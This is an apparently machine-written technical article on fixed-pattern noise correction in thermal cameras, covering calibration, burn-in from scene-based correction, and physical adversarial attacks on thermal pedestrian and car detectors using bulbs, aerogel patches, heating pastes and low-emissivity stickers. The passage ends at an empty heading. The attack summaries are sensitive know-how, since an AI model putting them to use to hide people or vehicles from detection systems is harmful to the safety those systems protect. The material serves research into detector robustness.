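# Fixed-pattern noise in thermal cameras as a way to mislead recognition models

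## Why thermal cameras have fixed-pattern noise and how they remove it

A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. It needs no visible light, so it works at night and works better than an ordinary camera in smoke and fog. Carmakers, drone manufacturers and operators of surveillance and inspection systems use thermal cameras for this reason. In many of these systems, nobody watches the image, which goes straight to an object detector, a model trained to draw boxes around pedestrians, cars and other objects.

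The sensor is an infrared focal-plane array, a grid of heat-sensitive pixels on which the lens forms its image. Each pixel responds slightly differently to the same radiation. These differences are called non-uniformity, and the resulting image error is called fixed-pattern noise because it stays in the same pixels or drifts only slowly, whereas random noise changes with every frame. A thermal camera has to estimate and remove this pattern continually. If the estimate is wrong, the camera adds shapes that are not in the scene or weakens shapes that are, and the object detector receives the faulty image. Such leftover imprints have been a familiar image fault since the 1990s. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can create them with a heat source, causing vehicle-mounted cameras to detect pedestrians who are not there.

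### From radiation to a number

Most affordable thermal cameras use microbolometers. A microbolometer is a pixel with a thin film, usually of vanadium oxide or amorphous silicon, that warms slightly as it absorbs infrared radiation. *Modeling and Compensating Temperature-Dependent Non-Uniformity Noise in IR Microbolometer Cameras* (Wolf, Pezoa and Figueroa, 2016) describes how the camera measures this warming. The film's electrical resistance changes roughly in proportion to the change in its temperature. The camera passes a known current through the film, measures the voltage and converts it to a whole number, typically on a 14-bit scale from 0 to 16,383. One step on that scale is called a count.

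Wolf and colleagues' model includes four sources of heat in the film: radiation from the scene, radiation from the camera's housing, the power that the measuring current dissipates in the pixel, and changes in the temperature around the array. The film's resistance depends on their combined effect, so a single reading isn't enough to separate the scene's contribution from the rest.

More expensive cameras avoid much of this by using photon detectors, which respond directly to light particles and which a cryogenic cooler keeps at around −196 °C. Microbolometers need no such cooler, which makes them small and cheap. According to *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021), most low-cost models also lack temperature control for the array, so their non-uniformity drifts slowly.

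The tolerance for such errors is very small. According to Orżanowski (2016), *Nonuniformity correction algorithm with efficient pixel offset estimation*, a one-degree change in the scene alters the signal by about 2 percent in the long-wave infrared band, where microbolometers work. To show differences of 0.02 degrees, a camera therefore needs pixels that agree to within 0.04 percent. Raw arrays are far less uniform than that, and an unprocessed frame can be so uneven that a viewer cannot make out the scene.

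### Where the pattern comes from

The finest-grained part of the pattern comes from manufacturing. Small variations in pixel size or semiconductor quality give each pixel its own sensitivity and baseline output (Riou, Berrebi and Brémond, 2004, *Nonuniformity correction and thermal drift compensation of thermal infrared camera*). In the image, this looks like grain that does not move.

Stripes have a different cause. *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks* (Oz, Sochen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the pixels in a line usually share readout electronics, so a slight mismatch between two readout circuits makes one whole line brighter or darker than the next. If the circuitry handles both rows and columns as units, the lines run in both directions, as *Contrast Enhancement Method Using Region-Based Dynamic Clipping Technique* (2024) describes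 for night-vision cameras.

Heat from the lens and housing adds smooth shading across large parts of the frame. Some of the stray radiation reaches the array directly, and some is an unfocused reflection of the array itself off the lens surfaces, called the narcissus effect. Oz and colleagues pointed a FLIR Tau 2, a common low-cost camera, at a blackbody, a laboratory surface that radiates evenly at a known temperature. They held the blackbody at 40 °C and changed only the temperature around the camera, from 18.1 to 53.7 °C. The overall reading shifted, by different amounts in different parts of the image. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Imaging for Autonomous Power Inspection*, call a typical form of this shading, with a bright centre and dark edges, the "pot lid effect".

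Some pixels give no response, or one too extreme or noisy to correct. The camera maker Cedip, where two of Riou's team worked, rejected any pixel whose sensitivity differed from the array's average by more than 25 percent or whose resting level differed by more than 30 percent, and it also set a limit on noise. In 2002, about 1.5 pixels per thousand failed these tests. Cameras replace the readings of such pixels instead of correcting them. Oh, Choi and colleagues built a processor for an uncooled array, described in *An SoC FPGA-based Integrated Real-time Image Processor* (2023), that stores a map of known dead pixels and fills each one with the median of its neighbours. It does the same to any other pixel that differs too much from the average around it.

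### Two-point correction

For the pixels that do work, engineers use a simple model. If x is the radiation that reaches a pixel, in counts on an ideal scale, and y is the number the pixel reports, then

y = g·x + o

where g is the pixel's gain (how strongly it responds) and o is its offset (what it reports when x is zero). Fixed-pattern noise is the variation of g and o across the array. Non-uniformity correction is the step that estimates both for each pixel and removes the differences.

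Two unknowns need two measurements. The manufacturer shows the camera a uniform cold surface and then a uniform hot one, with levels L and H, and records what each pixel reports, y_L and y_H. The aim is a correcting gain G and a correcting offset O that turn those reports back into the true levels:

G·y_L + O = L  
G·y_H + O = H

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes O and leaves G = (H − L) / (y_H − y_L). Substituting G into the first equation gives O = L − G·y_L. In practice, L and H are averages over the whole array, so the procedure makes the pixels' readings consistent with each other but does not ensure that they match the true temperature.

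An ideal pixel, A, outputs y = x, while pixel B, which is 10 percent too sensitive and starts 30 counts too high, outputs y = 1.1x + 30. At references of 1,000 and 2,000 counts, B outputs 1,130 and 2,230. To match A, the camera multiplies B's output by a gain of 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.909 and adds an offset of 1,000 − 0.909 × 1,130 = −27.3. If both pixels then receive 1,500 counts from a wall, B outputs 1,680, which the camera corrects to 1,500. The camera stores one gain and one offset for every pixel, and the table of offsets is called the offset map.

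Two-point correction works well while conditions are stable. Riou and colleagues tested it on a cooled camera facing a uniform surface at 30 °C. The variation between pixels, measured as one standard deviation, fell from the equivalent of 1.9 degrees to 0.026 degrees. Oh and colleagues, whose correction also compensates for the array's temperature, reported that the pixel-to-pixel error of their uncooled array fell from about 6.6 percent of full scale to 0.33 percent. Two-point correction is decades old, and Guo and colleagues still describe it as the mainstream scheme in 2026.

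### Drift and the shutter

If the camera warms up and pixel B's offset rises by 15 counts, the pixel now reports y = 1.1x + 45. The stored correction is still based on the old offset, so it multiplies the extra 15 counts by 0.909 and leaves an error of 13.6 counts at every level of radiation. On the Tau 2 that Wolf and colleagues tested, 5 counts correspond to 0.14 °C, so this pixel would show a false temperature difference of nearly 0.4 °C. A few hundred neighbouring pixels with the same drift would make a faint patch in the image.

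Real cameras drift this way. Wolf and colleagues calibrated their Tau 2 by the two-point method with its array at 26 °C, then varied the array's temperature between 11 and 34 °C. The correction gave a clean image only at 26 °C. Manufacturers partly correct for the drift with several sets of factory values. FLIR gives its Boson and Tau 2 cameras a series of correction tables, each valid for part of the operating range, and the camera chooses one based on its temperature. Oh and colleagues fit a curve to each pixel's response to array temperature and subtract the predicted drift before the two-point step. Neither method removes all of the drift, because the temperature sensors inside cameras are coarse and the array can warm faster than they register.

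So the camera has to measure its errors again in use, usually by flat-field correction. A small opaque shutter swings in front of the array. Every pixel should now receive the same radiation, so any difference between the readings is the camera's own error. One reference gives one equation per pixel, which is enough to solve for one unknown, so the camera keeps the factory gain and recalculates the offset. If the shutter should read 1,500 counts and the drifted pixel B reads 1,695, its new offset is 1,500 − 0.909 × 1,695 = −40.9, which removes the 13.6-count error at every signal level.

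While the shutter is closed, the camera receives nothing from the scene, so the video freezes. The length of the freeze depends mostly on how many shutter frames the camera averages. Random noise in those frames ends up in the offset map and stays there until the next update, but averaging N frames reduces it by a factor of the square root of N. Orżanowski found that his microbolometer array needed more than 16 frames before the fixed pattern fell below the random noise. He considers 50 to 100 frames sufficient in many cases, which takes one to two seconds at his camera's 53 frames a second. Oh and colleagues used only four frames plus one for the calculation, a total of about a twelfth of a second at their frame rate. A viewer would see only a flicker, but even a short gap matters for a vehicle or drone, and Guo and colleagues list the interruption among the method's drawbacks.

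The interval between updates varies as well. The FLIR camera in *Uncooled Microbolometer Arrays for Ground Based Astronomy* (2019) closed its shutter about every two and a half minutes, or sooner if the temperature changed markedly, and its counts climbed steadily in between. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that two to five minutes is typical. With 64 averaged frames, Orżanowski's array kept its fixed pattern below the random noise for 12 minutes, though that was in a laboratory.

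An internal shutter sits between the lens and the array, so it hides the lens during the measurement, and the offset map leaves out heat from the lens and part of the housing. Orżanowski found that twenty minutes after a full calibration, an ordinary shutter update left a fixed pattern of about 14 counts, mostly smooth shading. When he instead used the shutter only to measure how far each pixel had drifted since the factory calibration, which had included the lens, the remaining pattern fell to between 3.6 and 4.9 counts. *StarDICE IV* (Sommer, Plez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct solution for a Tau 2 camera that monitors clouds beside a telescope. A motor swings a copper plate covered in dull black tape in front of the lens, so the camera views the reference through the same optics as the sky.

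Strong radiation can leave marks that a shutter does not fully clear. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports streaks across images from a FLIR Boson flown on a spacecraft, and says the Sun probably caused them by crossing the field of view as the craft turned. More frequent flat-field corrections improved the images only modestly.

### From the corrected image to the object detector

After correction, each pixel still has 14 or 16 bits, far more than a screen shows or most object detectors take as input. Equalization maps these values to an 8-bit image with 256 grey levels and usable contrast. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) describes several versions of this step found in the public collections of infrared drone footage. The simplest stretches the range between the darkest and brightest pixel evenly over the available grey levels. The most common,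 histogram equalization, gives more grey levels to the values that occur most often. In nearly all the collections, the mapping changed from frame to frame with the content of the scene, so a very hot object can leave less contrast for everything else.

Equalization comes after correction, so it amplifies any fixed-pattern noise that the correction has left. With an even stretch, the 13.6 counts from pixel B become between three and four grey levels in a street scene that spans 1,000 counts, which is hard to notice, but 17 grey levels in a flat, foggy scene that spans 200 counts. The object detector receives only the 8-bit result. Lenhard and colleagues note that one generally cannot recover the sensor's signal from it without knowing the exact mapping, which recordings seldom document.

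Developers commonly train a detection model on colour photographs and then fine-tune it on thermal images. For each object it finds, the model returns a box, a label and a confidence score, and the system discards boxes whose score is below a chosen threshold.

### How researchers measure the damage

One of two measures that recur in the research on attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test images in which the attack has its intended effect. For Bhupathiraju and colleagues' false pedestrians, it is the share of images with the planted shape in which the model reports a pedestrian. If an attack aims to hide a real person, the intended effect is a missed detection. The success rate depends on the confidence threshold, which their tests set at 0.25 for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, two members of a popular family of fast detectors, and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage design.

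The other measure, mAP@50, describes a detector's accuracy over a whole set of images on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct if the area where it overlaps the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, a predicted box of the right size passes if it sits 10 pixels too far to the side (a ratio of 0.6) and fails at 15 pixels (0.45). The evaluator then goes through the predictions from the most to the least confident and tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

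Both numbers should be compared with how the models perform without an attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' models scored 0.35, 0.30 and 0.73 for pedestrians on the same thermal driving images, so a fall to 0.1 is a much larger drop for the third model than for the first two. The best drone detector that Lenhard and colleagues trained missed more than 40 percent of the drones even without an attack.

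### When the reference is the scene

A closed shutter gives the array nearly the same view whatever is in front of the camera. Many vehicle cameras work without a shutter because their video must not stop. They use scene-based correction, which estimates the pixel errors from ordinary video. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe such a camera as averaging frames over a cycle of a few minutes, then calculating an offset for each pixel and applying it until the next cycle ends. A hot object that stays in view during the cycle raises the estimate for the pixels it covers.

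Suppose the camera assumes a uniform level of 1,500 counts during an update, but a warm object in front of pixel B delivers 1,700. B outputs 1,915. To bring that down to 1,500, the camera sets B's offset to −240.9, when the correct value is −40.9. After the object leaves, B receives 1,500 counts, but the corrected image shows 1,300. Every pixel the object covered has the same error, so the image shows a cold patch in the object's shape where the scene has none. The camera has no second measurement of its pixel errors to check the offset map against, so it keeps subtracting 200 counts too many until the next update.

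## The 1990s to the 2010s: correction from the scene and the burn-in fault

Scene-based correction is much older than the vehicle cameras that now depend on it. *RASC* (2026), a paper on calibrating dense sensor arrays, credits Narendra and Foss with the original shutterless system. Most later work builds on two methods from the 1990s, constant statistics and Scribner's least-mean-squares method. Both methods leave an imprint when an object stays in one place too long, and engineers spent the next two decades trying to prevent this.

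### Why engineers wanted to do without a shutter

Much of the early demand was military. Juliano (1996), in *Study of Scene-Based Nonuniformity Compensation in Infrared Focal Plane Arrays*, explains that the first infrared imagers swept a small row of pixels across the scene, and manufacturers could match so few pixels fairly easily. An array that views the whole scene at once has far more pixels to match. A reference source is hard to fit in the nose of a missile, and an engagement may last only seconds, so the camera has to correct itself within a few frames. The problem develops more slowly on aircraft. Hardie, Baxley and colleagues (2009), in *Scene-Based Nonuniformity Correction with Reduced Ghosting Using a Gated LMS Algorithm*, used video from a camera that was well calibrated on the ground but drifted in flight as the temperature around it changed.

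Uncooled cameras drift even indoors. In *Adaptive Infrared Non-Uniformity Correction*, Means, Von Tersch and Scribner (1999) connected a Boeing microbolometer camera to a desktop computer and panned it across a laboratory bench. About 80 percent of the radiation the camera's pixels sensed came from the body of the lens. When the room warmed by three degrees, many pixels came close to saturation. A fixed two-point correction left clear errors even while the room stayed between about 21 and 22 °C.

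Correction with an internal shutter misses the part of this drift that comes from the lens. Hogasten (2011) adds, in the FLIR patent *Scene based non-uniformity correction systems and methods*, that pixels do not respond perfectly linearly, so offsets measured at the shutter's temperature may not suit a scene at another temperature. Correction from the scene avoids the shutter's moving parts and the video freezing while it closes. However, Rossi, Diani and Corsini (2011) acknowledge in *Improved nonuniformity correction using bilateral filters* that it needs more computation, calibrates less accurately and depends on what is in view.

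### Constant statistics

If a camera pans across a street for long enough, sky, walls and people pass over every pixel, and each pixel should receive about the same mix of radiation. A pixel whose output is higher on average than its neighbours' must then have a higher offset, and one whose output varies more must have a higher gain. Harris and Chiang (1999), in *Nonuniformity Correction Of Infrared Image Sequences Using The Constant-statistics Constraint*, built a correction on this principle. For each pixel, the camera keeps a running mean M of the output y and a running measure S of its spread, which is the average distance from the mean. The corrected value is

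(y − M) / S

Pixels A and B from the two-point example show why this works. A outputs y = x and B outputs y = 1.1x + 30. Suppose the radiation at both averages 1,500 counts over time and typically lies 100 counts above or below that. A then has a mean of 1,500 and a spread of 100, while B has a mean of 1,680 and a spread of 110. When a person comes into view and the radiation rises to 1,700 counts, A outputs 1,700 and B outputs 1,900. Subtracting each pixel's mean and dividing by its spread gives 200 / 100 = 2 for A and 220 / 110 = 2 for B. The camera then applies the same gain and offset to every pixel to bring the image back to a normal range.

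To follow slow drift, the camera gives recent frames more influence than old ones. At each update it calculates

new M = (1 − w)·M + w·y

where w is a small weight. Hardie and colleagues tested a weight of 0.008, with which a frame's influence falls to 37 percent after about 124 further frames. A smaller weight gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to reach it.

All of this depends on the right kind of motion. If a camera pans along a skyline, the upper pixels record only sky and the lower ones mostly ground, so their averages differ for reasons unrelated to the sensor. According to Hardie and colleagues, the offsets of pixels that record only bright content become far too negative. The values of these pixels also usually vary little, which raises their gain and cancels part of the error.

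### Scribner's least-mean-squares method

Dean Scribner's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory compared each pixel with its surroundings instead of with its own history. Scribner, Sarkady and colleagues (1993), in *Adaptive retina-like preprocessing for imaging detector arrays*, modelled the processing on early vision in the vertebrate retina. At each update the camera

- applies the current gain G and offset O to the pixel's output y, as in two-point correction;
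- blurs the frame, which gives each pixel a target value based on its neighbourhood;
- subtracts the target from the corrected value, which gives an error e;
- moves the offset and the gain a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new O = O − ε·e  
new G = G − ε·e·y

The step size ε sets the speed. Repeating these steps reduces the average of the squared error, which gives the method its name. Means and colleagues blurred over 15 by 15 pixels, and Hardie and colleagues over 21 by 21.

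Pixel B's drift left it 13.6 counts too high. If its neighbourhood averages 1,500 counts, B shows 1,513.6, and a step size of 0.05 lowers its offset by 0.68 counts in one frame. The remaining error shrinks by 5 percent with each further frame, so after 60 frames only about 0.6 counts are left. (This leaves the gain alone, as many versions of the method do.)

The target may be quite wrong in any single frame. A pixel on the edge of a warm body differs from its blurred surroundings, so the update moves its offset in the wrong direction. The method needs enough motion to put the pixel sometimes on the warm side of an edge and sometimes on the cold side, so that these differences cancel out over many frames. It doesn't need every pixel to receive the same mix of radiation, so a skyline is much less of a problem than it is for constant statistics.

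Correction by blurring only partly removes column stripes, because a column of pixels that reads too high also raises the neighbourhood average. Means and colleagues therefore measured each column's long-term deviation from the image average and subtracted it before the main correction. Smooth shading survives almost completely because it looks the same before and after blurring, so Hardie and colleagues recommend a separate correction for it.

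### How a stationary object burns in

Consider one pixel under constant statistics, with the gain held fixed. Its running mean M has settled on the background level. An object that is C counts warmer then covers the pixel and stays there. At each update M moves a fraction w of the way towards the new level, so the remaining gap is multiplied by (1 − w). After n updates the gap is C(1 − w)^n, and the error in M is the rest:

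C·(1 − (1 − w)^n)

Once the object leaves, the mean moves back towards the background at the same rate, and m further updates multiply the error by (1 − w)^m.

With w = 0.01 and C = 100, the error after 100 updates is 100 × (1 − 0.366), or about 63 counts. While the object is in view, its contrast in the corrected image fades from 100 counts to 37. After it leaves, the background in its place appears 63 counts too cold. Another 200 updates reduce the error to 8.5 counts.

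With a smaller weight, the error both builds up and fades more slowly. With w = 0.001, the same 100 updates leave an error of only 9.5 counts, but 7.8 of them remain 200 updates later. An object that stays for 1,000 updates still leaves 63 counts, which now take 2,000 updates to fall to 8.5. Harris and Chiang (1998) reported in *Minimizing The "ghosting" Artifact In Scene-based Nonuniformity Correction* that an object that moves too little can burn in and remain visible for thousands of images after it has left. Weights of about this size are enough to explain that effect.

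The same formula describes the offset in Scribner's method if ε replaces w and C is the difference between the object and its blurred surroundings. With a step size of 0.05, a pause of 50 frames turns 92 percent of that difference into error. After another 50 frames of motion, the error falls to 7 percent of the difference. This fits an experiment by Hardie and colleagues, who repeatedly paused a panning camera for 50 to 100 frames and saw clear imprints for about 50 frames after each pause.

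Constant statistics imprints the object's whole silhouette, whereas Scribner's method imprints mainly the edges of a large, even object, because the interior is nearly identical to its own blurred version. Rossi, Diani and Corsini (2010), in *A comparison of deghosting techniques in adaptive nonuniformity correction for IR focal-plane*, describe the imprint as a reverse image in the place where the object used to be. Most of these papers call the imprint a ghost and the remedies deghosting, but burn-in is unrelated to a lens ghost, which is a reflection inside the lens.

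### Updating only when something changes

Harris and Chiang changed the update for when burn-in was likely. In Hardie and colleagues' description of the rule, the camera updates a pixel's mean and spread only if that pixel's output has changed by more than a threshold since the previous frame. An object that arrives and then stays still triggers one update instead of 100. With w = 0.01 and a contrast of 100 counts, the resulting error is 1 count instead of 63.

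Means and colleagues added a similar gate to Scribner's method. They updated the gains and offsets about once a second, and only for pixels that had changed since the last sample. They detected changes by comparing the blurred images, which contain much less random noise, so they could set the threshold low. Hardie and colleagues refined the test by comparing each pixel's blurred value with its blurred value when that pixel was last updated. Comparing it with the previous frame would mostly select pixels at sharp edges, where the target is least accurate, and miss the gently varying areas where the method works best.

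In Hardie and colleagues' test with pauses, the gated methods' error stayed level while the camera stood still, but the ungated methods' error rose. They then took 2,234 frames of infrared video from an aircraft, repeated the last frame 100 times to imitate a pause, and jumped to a different frame. Both ungated methods left obvious imprints of the repeated frame, but the gated versions did not.

Burn-in fades only through updates, so when a gate blocks them during a still scene, any imprint already in the offset map stays there. Sensor drift also goes uncorrected during that time. Even with motion, correction can be slow. In Means and colleagues' camera, most offset errors were gone after 1,000 frames, but the values took 50,000 frames to settle fully, which is almost half an hour at 30 frames a second. The camera updates them only every thirtieth frame, which causes much of that delay.

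Very hot objects can also get past a gate that checks only for change. By the formula above, an object 5,000 counts above the background leaves an error of about 150 counts after three updates at w = 0.01. If the object moves through the view, the pixel values change, so the gate stays open. Hardie and colleagues saw this when their aircraft flew over a hot steam pipe, which disturbed the correction around it even though it crossed each pixel only briefly. They added a brightness limit that excluded from a pixel's statistics any value more than four times its usual spread away from its mean, and this greatly reduced the disturbance.

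### Other remedies

*Fast Adaptive Nonuniformity Correction for Infrared Focal-Plane Array Detectors* (Vera and Torres, 2005) makes the step size in Scribner's method depend on the image. The step is small where brightness varies strongly within a small area, since the blurred target is unreliable there, and large in flat areas. Unlike most remedies, this one speeds up convergence, because the correction takes fewer large steps in the wrong direction. It also works well with hot objects like the steam pipe, whose edges produce so much local variation that the step almost vanishes. But the step never reaches zero, so the scene still burns in if the camera pauses for long enough.

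Rossi and colleagues instead improved the target with a bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges sharp. In their 2011 test, they added simulated fixed-pattern noise to real infrared video with horizons and hot points and measured how far the estimated offsets were from the true ones. The bilateral filter did better than both the original method and a version that used edge detection. The user must choose how large a brightness difference counts as an edge, which is hard to get right. If the setting is too small, the filter treats strong sensor noise as edges and preserves it.

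*Temporal statistics de-ghosting for adaptive non-uniformity correction in infrared focal plane arrays* (Rossi, Diani and Corsini, 2010) describes another remedy, which uses the error signal's statistics over time. An edge that passes over a pixel disturbs this signal briefly, whereas a faulty offset is present in every frame. The method's main advantage is that it needs less computation, which matters in a camera that must process every frame in real time.

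Zhang and Zhao's *Scene-Based Nonuniformity Correction Using Local Constant Statistics* (2008) relaxed the constant-statistics assumption that every pixel in the frame sees the same mix of radiation, requiring this only within a small region around each pixel. The method separates the estimated gain and offset maps into fine and coarse structure, then attributes the fine part to sensor noise and the coarse part to the scene. A skyline therefore no longer causes an error. However, smooth shading from a warm lens is also coarse, so the method treats it as part of the scene and leaves it in the image.

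In Hogasten's patent, the camera instead estimates how far the scene has shifted between two frames and finds pairs of pixels that have recorded the same point. It treats any difference between their readings as sensor error. With movement in two directions, the offset map can settle within five to ten seconds at 30 frames a second. This approach also fails if something in the scene moves on its own, because the paired pixels then record different things and the difference enters the map as a false offset. To guard against errors, the patent says the camera can ignore edges and pixels whose motion is uncertain, and reject large differences once the map has settled. It can also limit each correction, so that a measured error of 20 units changes the offset by only 5. Hogasten proposed the limit to prevent image artifacts, but it would also slow deliberate corruption of the map.

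### How the methods compare

Since nobody knows the true image behind a real infrared recording, Hardie and colleagues devised a consistency test. They corrected the middle frame of the flight video twice, once with a correction learned from the earlier frames and once with one learned from the later frames in reverse order. A perfect method would give the same image both times. The average difference, in counts on the 14-bit scale, was:

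| Method | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Constant statistics | 89.3 |
| Constant statistics, change gate | 59.6 |
| Constant statistics, change gate and brightness limit | 44.8 |
| Least mean squares | 26.6 |
| Least mean squares, step size set by local variation | 7.9 |
| The same with a change gate | 7.4 |

The average error of the two versions is at least half the difference between them, so plain constant statistics was wrong by at least 45 counts on average. A small difference is weaker evidence, because both versions can have similar errors. The gate adds little in the last row because the aircraft rarely paused.

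Published results on convergence speed conflict. In an earlier paper, *Nonuniformity Correction Using The Constant-statistics Constraint*, Harris and Chiang reported that their method compared well with Scribner's. Hardie and colleagues found Scribner's method much faster, with a usable image after about 30 frames. The settings explain part of the difference, since a step size of 0.05 gives a memory of about 20 frames, while the weight Hardie's group used for constant statistics gave a memory of 124 frames. However, constant statistics can't safely use such a short memory as 20 frames, because each pixel needs time to be exposed to a representative sample of the scene.

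Scribner's method with a change gate became the most widely used remedy. *An Adaptive Deghosting Method in Neural Network-Based Infrared Detectors Nonuniformity Correction* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2018) describes conditions in which it fails. The researchers pointed a cooled camera at a cluttered room and repeatedly blocked the view with a hand. Each time the hand came or went, the pixels changed and the gate opened, but the same edges of the room kept returning to the same pixels, so the method gradually burned them in. Shaking the camera in front of buildings had a similar effect, and some imprints appeared even when an uncooled camera moved at random.

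Li and colleagues added a rule that stops updates at edges. It stops fewer updates at first, while sensor noise is strong, and becomes stricter once the offset map has settled. Their method left far fewer imprints and converged as fast as the gated one, although they report that stricter suppression of burn-in usually slows correction. It took 0.75 seconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 0.05 for the simpler gate. Faint details no stronger than the noise could still burn in during the early phase.

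Neural networks trained to recognise the noise offered another solution. *Fixed Pattern Noise Reduction for Infrared Images Based on Cascade Residual Attention* (2019) reports that its method left no imprints in test sequences where older methods left serious ones. However, *RASC* (2026) still lists slow convergence when there is little motion, and errors from stationary structure, as the weaknesses of scene-based correction.

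### A fault of image quality

Engineers judged all these methods by image quality. Hardie and colleagues measured pixel error and sharpness, Li and colleagues measured pixel error and roughness, and Means and colleagues relied largely on how the pictures looked. Diani and Corsini (2009), in *A technique for ghosting artifacts removal in scene-based methods for non-uniformity correction*, warned that burn-in could be very damaging to target detection and tracking. But a low image error is weak evidence that a particular target is still visible. In Juliano's tests on real infrared images, for example, two-point correction left a variation of 43 counts across the frame, and scene-based correction reduced it to as little as 17. She attributed the improvement to the filter's removal of background clutter, which was part of the scene, and did not test whether the filter also suppressed targets.

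None of the three experimental studies, by Means, Hardie and Li and their colleagues, involves an adversary. They examine burn-in caused by a camera that stops panning, a steam pipe, an unsteady mount and a hand in front of the lens, all treated as ordinary conditions of use. This is a little surprising, since the US Navy and Air Force paid for the first two studies, and Juliano's list of applications includes missile seekers and missile warning systems, which opponents have every reason to deceive. Bhupathiraju and colleagues published the first experiments on deliberate heat exposure in 2026.

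## 2021 to 2026: attacks that change the heat pattern of the scene

Physical attacks on thermal object detectors began in 2021 with scene-level attacks, in which a person or car carries something that changes the radiation from its surface. The camera records this radiation correctly, but the model no longer recognises the object. The idea came from work on ordinary cameras, where Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in 2019 that a person holding a printed patch could evade a detection model. Printed patterns don't work against thermal cameras, which record heat rather than colour, so researchers had to find other ways to make a pattern.

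### Light bulbs on a board

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, first let software choose the grey level of every pixel in a patch. The result misled the model but looked like noise, and they saw no practical way to reproduce it with warm and cold materials. They then took a thermal image of a single lit bulb. It appeared as a round spot that fades from the centre along a bell curve. For a bulb centred at (p, q), the added brightness at the point (x, y) is

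s · exp(−[(x − p)² + (y − q)²] / 2σ²)

where s is the brightness at the centre and σ the width of the spot. Measurement fixed both values, so the software had to choose only the positions of the bulbs, which meant almost a thousand times fewer values than before. In simulation, 22 spots lowered the average precision for pedestrians by 64 percent, compared with 75 percent for the free pattern. Raising the number to 36 gained less than three points more.

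The physical version was a handheld cardboard square 35 centimetres wide. The target was YOLOv3, an older YOLO model that the researchers had fine-tuned on thermal street images. They recorded 20 videos, half of them indoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees. Each volunteer walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with no board. The bulb board lowered average precision by 34.48 percent and the blank board by 14.91 percent. The bulbs therefore had an effect of their own, but covering part of the body accounted for more than two-fifths of the drop.

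The attack worked less well on other models. In simulation, the pattern optimised for YOLOv3 reduced the average precision of Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage detection model, by only 11.6 percent. A pattern optimised against three models together reduced it by 35.28 percent in simulation and by 21.67 percent with a real board.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the camera reproduces the scene faithfully. They noticed that the measured temperature of a bulb stayed the same at different distances, attributed this to the camera's correction, and concluded that the bulb's pixel value would stay the same too. This is a simplification even for a camera that works perfectly, because equalization often changes the grey levels from frame to frame.

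### Blocking heat instead of adding it

Bulbs need a power supply and glow visibly. Later designs mostly used passive materials. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), Zhu's group covered clothes with blocks of aerogel, a light insulating material, in a pattern similar to a QR code. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), Wei, Yu and Huang simplified this to a patch of aerogel that appears uniformly dark because it blocks most of the body's heat. Since the grey level is fixed, the software chooses only which parts of the body to cover.

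If the software is optimised only to lower the model's confidence, it selects scattered specks. Wei's team therefore added a reward for grouping the covered pixels together. This produced a shape that someone can cut out and lowered the success rate in simulation only slightly, from 100 to 93.6 percent. Patches with neither the optimised shape nor the optimised position always failed, so covering the body was not enough here. With a real patch, YOLOv3 missed a person facing the camera from 4 metres away in 94.67 percent of frames. The rate fell to 77.25 percent at 6 metres and 76.7 percent when the person sat down.

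Warming and cooling pastes fit inside clothing and can make some areas of a thermal image brighter and others darker. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes each block of paste by its position, length, angle and whether it is hot or cold. It assumes that the attacker sees only the model's output, including the confidence scores. With blocks on the front, side and back of the body, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time at most distances and angles. The paper reports that HOTCOLD Block, an earlier design with such pastes, worked only from the front.

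### Changing emissivity on cars

A surface can also look colder to a thermal camera than it is. Its emissivity is the share of the maximum possible thermal radiation that it gives off at a given temperature. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1 on car bodies with an emissivity of about 0.8. At the same temperature, the film emits about an eighth as much radiation as the car body. It also reflects more radiation from its surroundings, but outdoors much of that comes from a cold sky, so the film can still look colder.

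In tests on two real cars with their engines running, Faster R-CNN missed the car in 91.49 percent of images when it carried the optimised stickers. It missed only 6.21 percent with randomly shaped stickers of the same film, and 0.66 percent with no stickers. This result is more convincing than the bulb board's because the same film in random shapes had little effect. An hour after the engines were switched off, the detector still missed the car with the optimised stickers in 88.42 percent of images.

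### Optimising for many views

A car sticker has to work from every side, but many earlier attacks worked only for the image they were designed for. Zhu and colleagues ran the published code for the 2023 aerogel patches and found that it produced a new pattern for each image. For their stickers, they built a three-dimensional thermal model of the car and optimised one set of shapes for all horizontal directions, for camera heights from level to directly overhead, and for distances of 1 to 8 metres.

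Nearly all of these attacks use a method called expectation over transformation. The software adds the candidate pattern to many images and changes each one at random, for example by rotating it, shrinking it, altering its brightness or adding noise. It then looks for the pattern that minimises

the average of f(t(x)) over all images x and all random changes t

where x already contains the pattern and f is the model's confidence that the object is present. Suppose that pattern P gives a confidence of 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, while pattern Q gives 0.4 from both. P is better from the front, but Q has the lower average (0.4 against 0.5), so the software prefers Q. With a detection threshold of 0.5, Q hides the object from both directions and P from only one.

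If the attacker has a copy of the model, the software can calculate which small change to the pattern lowers the average fastest. Otherwise it tries a group of candidate patterns, keeps or combines the best ones and repeats. Even when the average is low, the attack can still work poorly from some views. In simulation, the car stickers' success rate was above 80 percent for most views but dipped at 2 metres and in two opposite horizontal directions.

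### One cold pattern for every pedestrian

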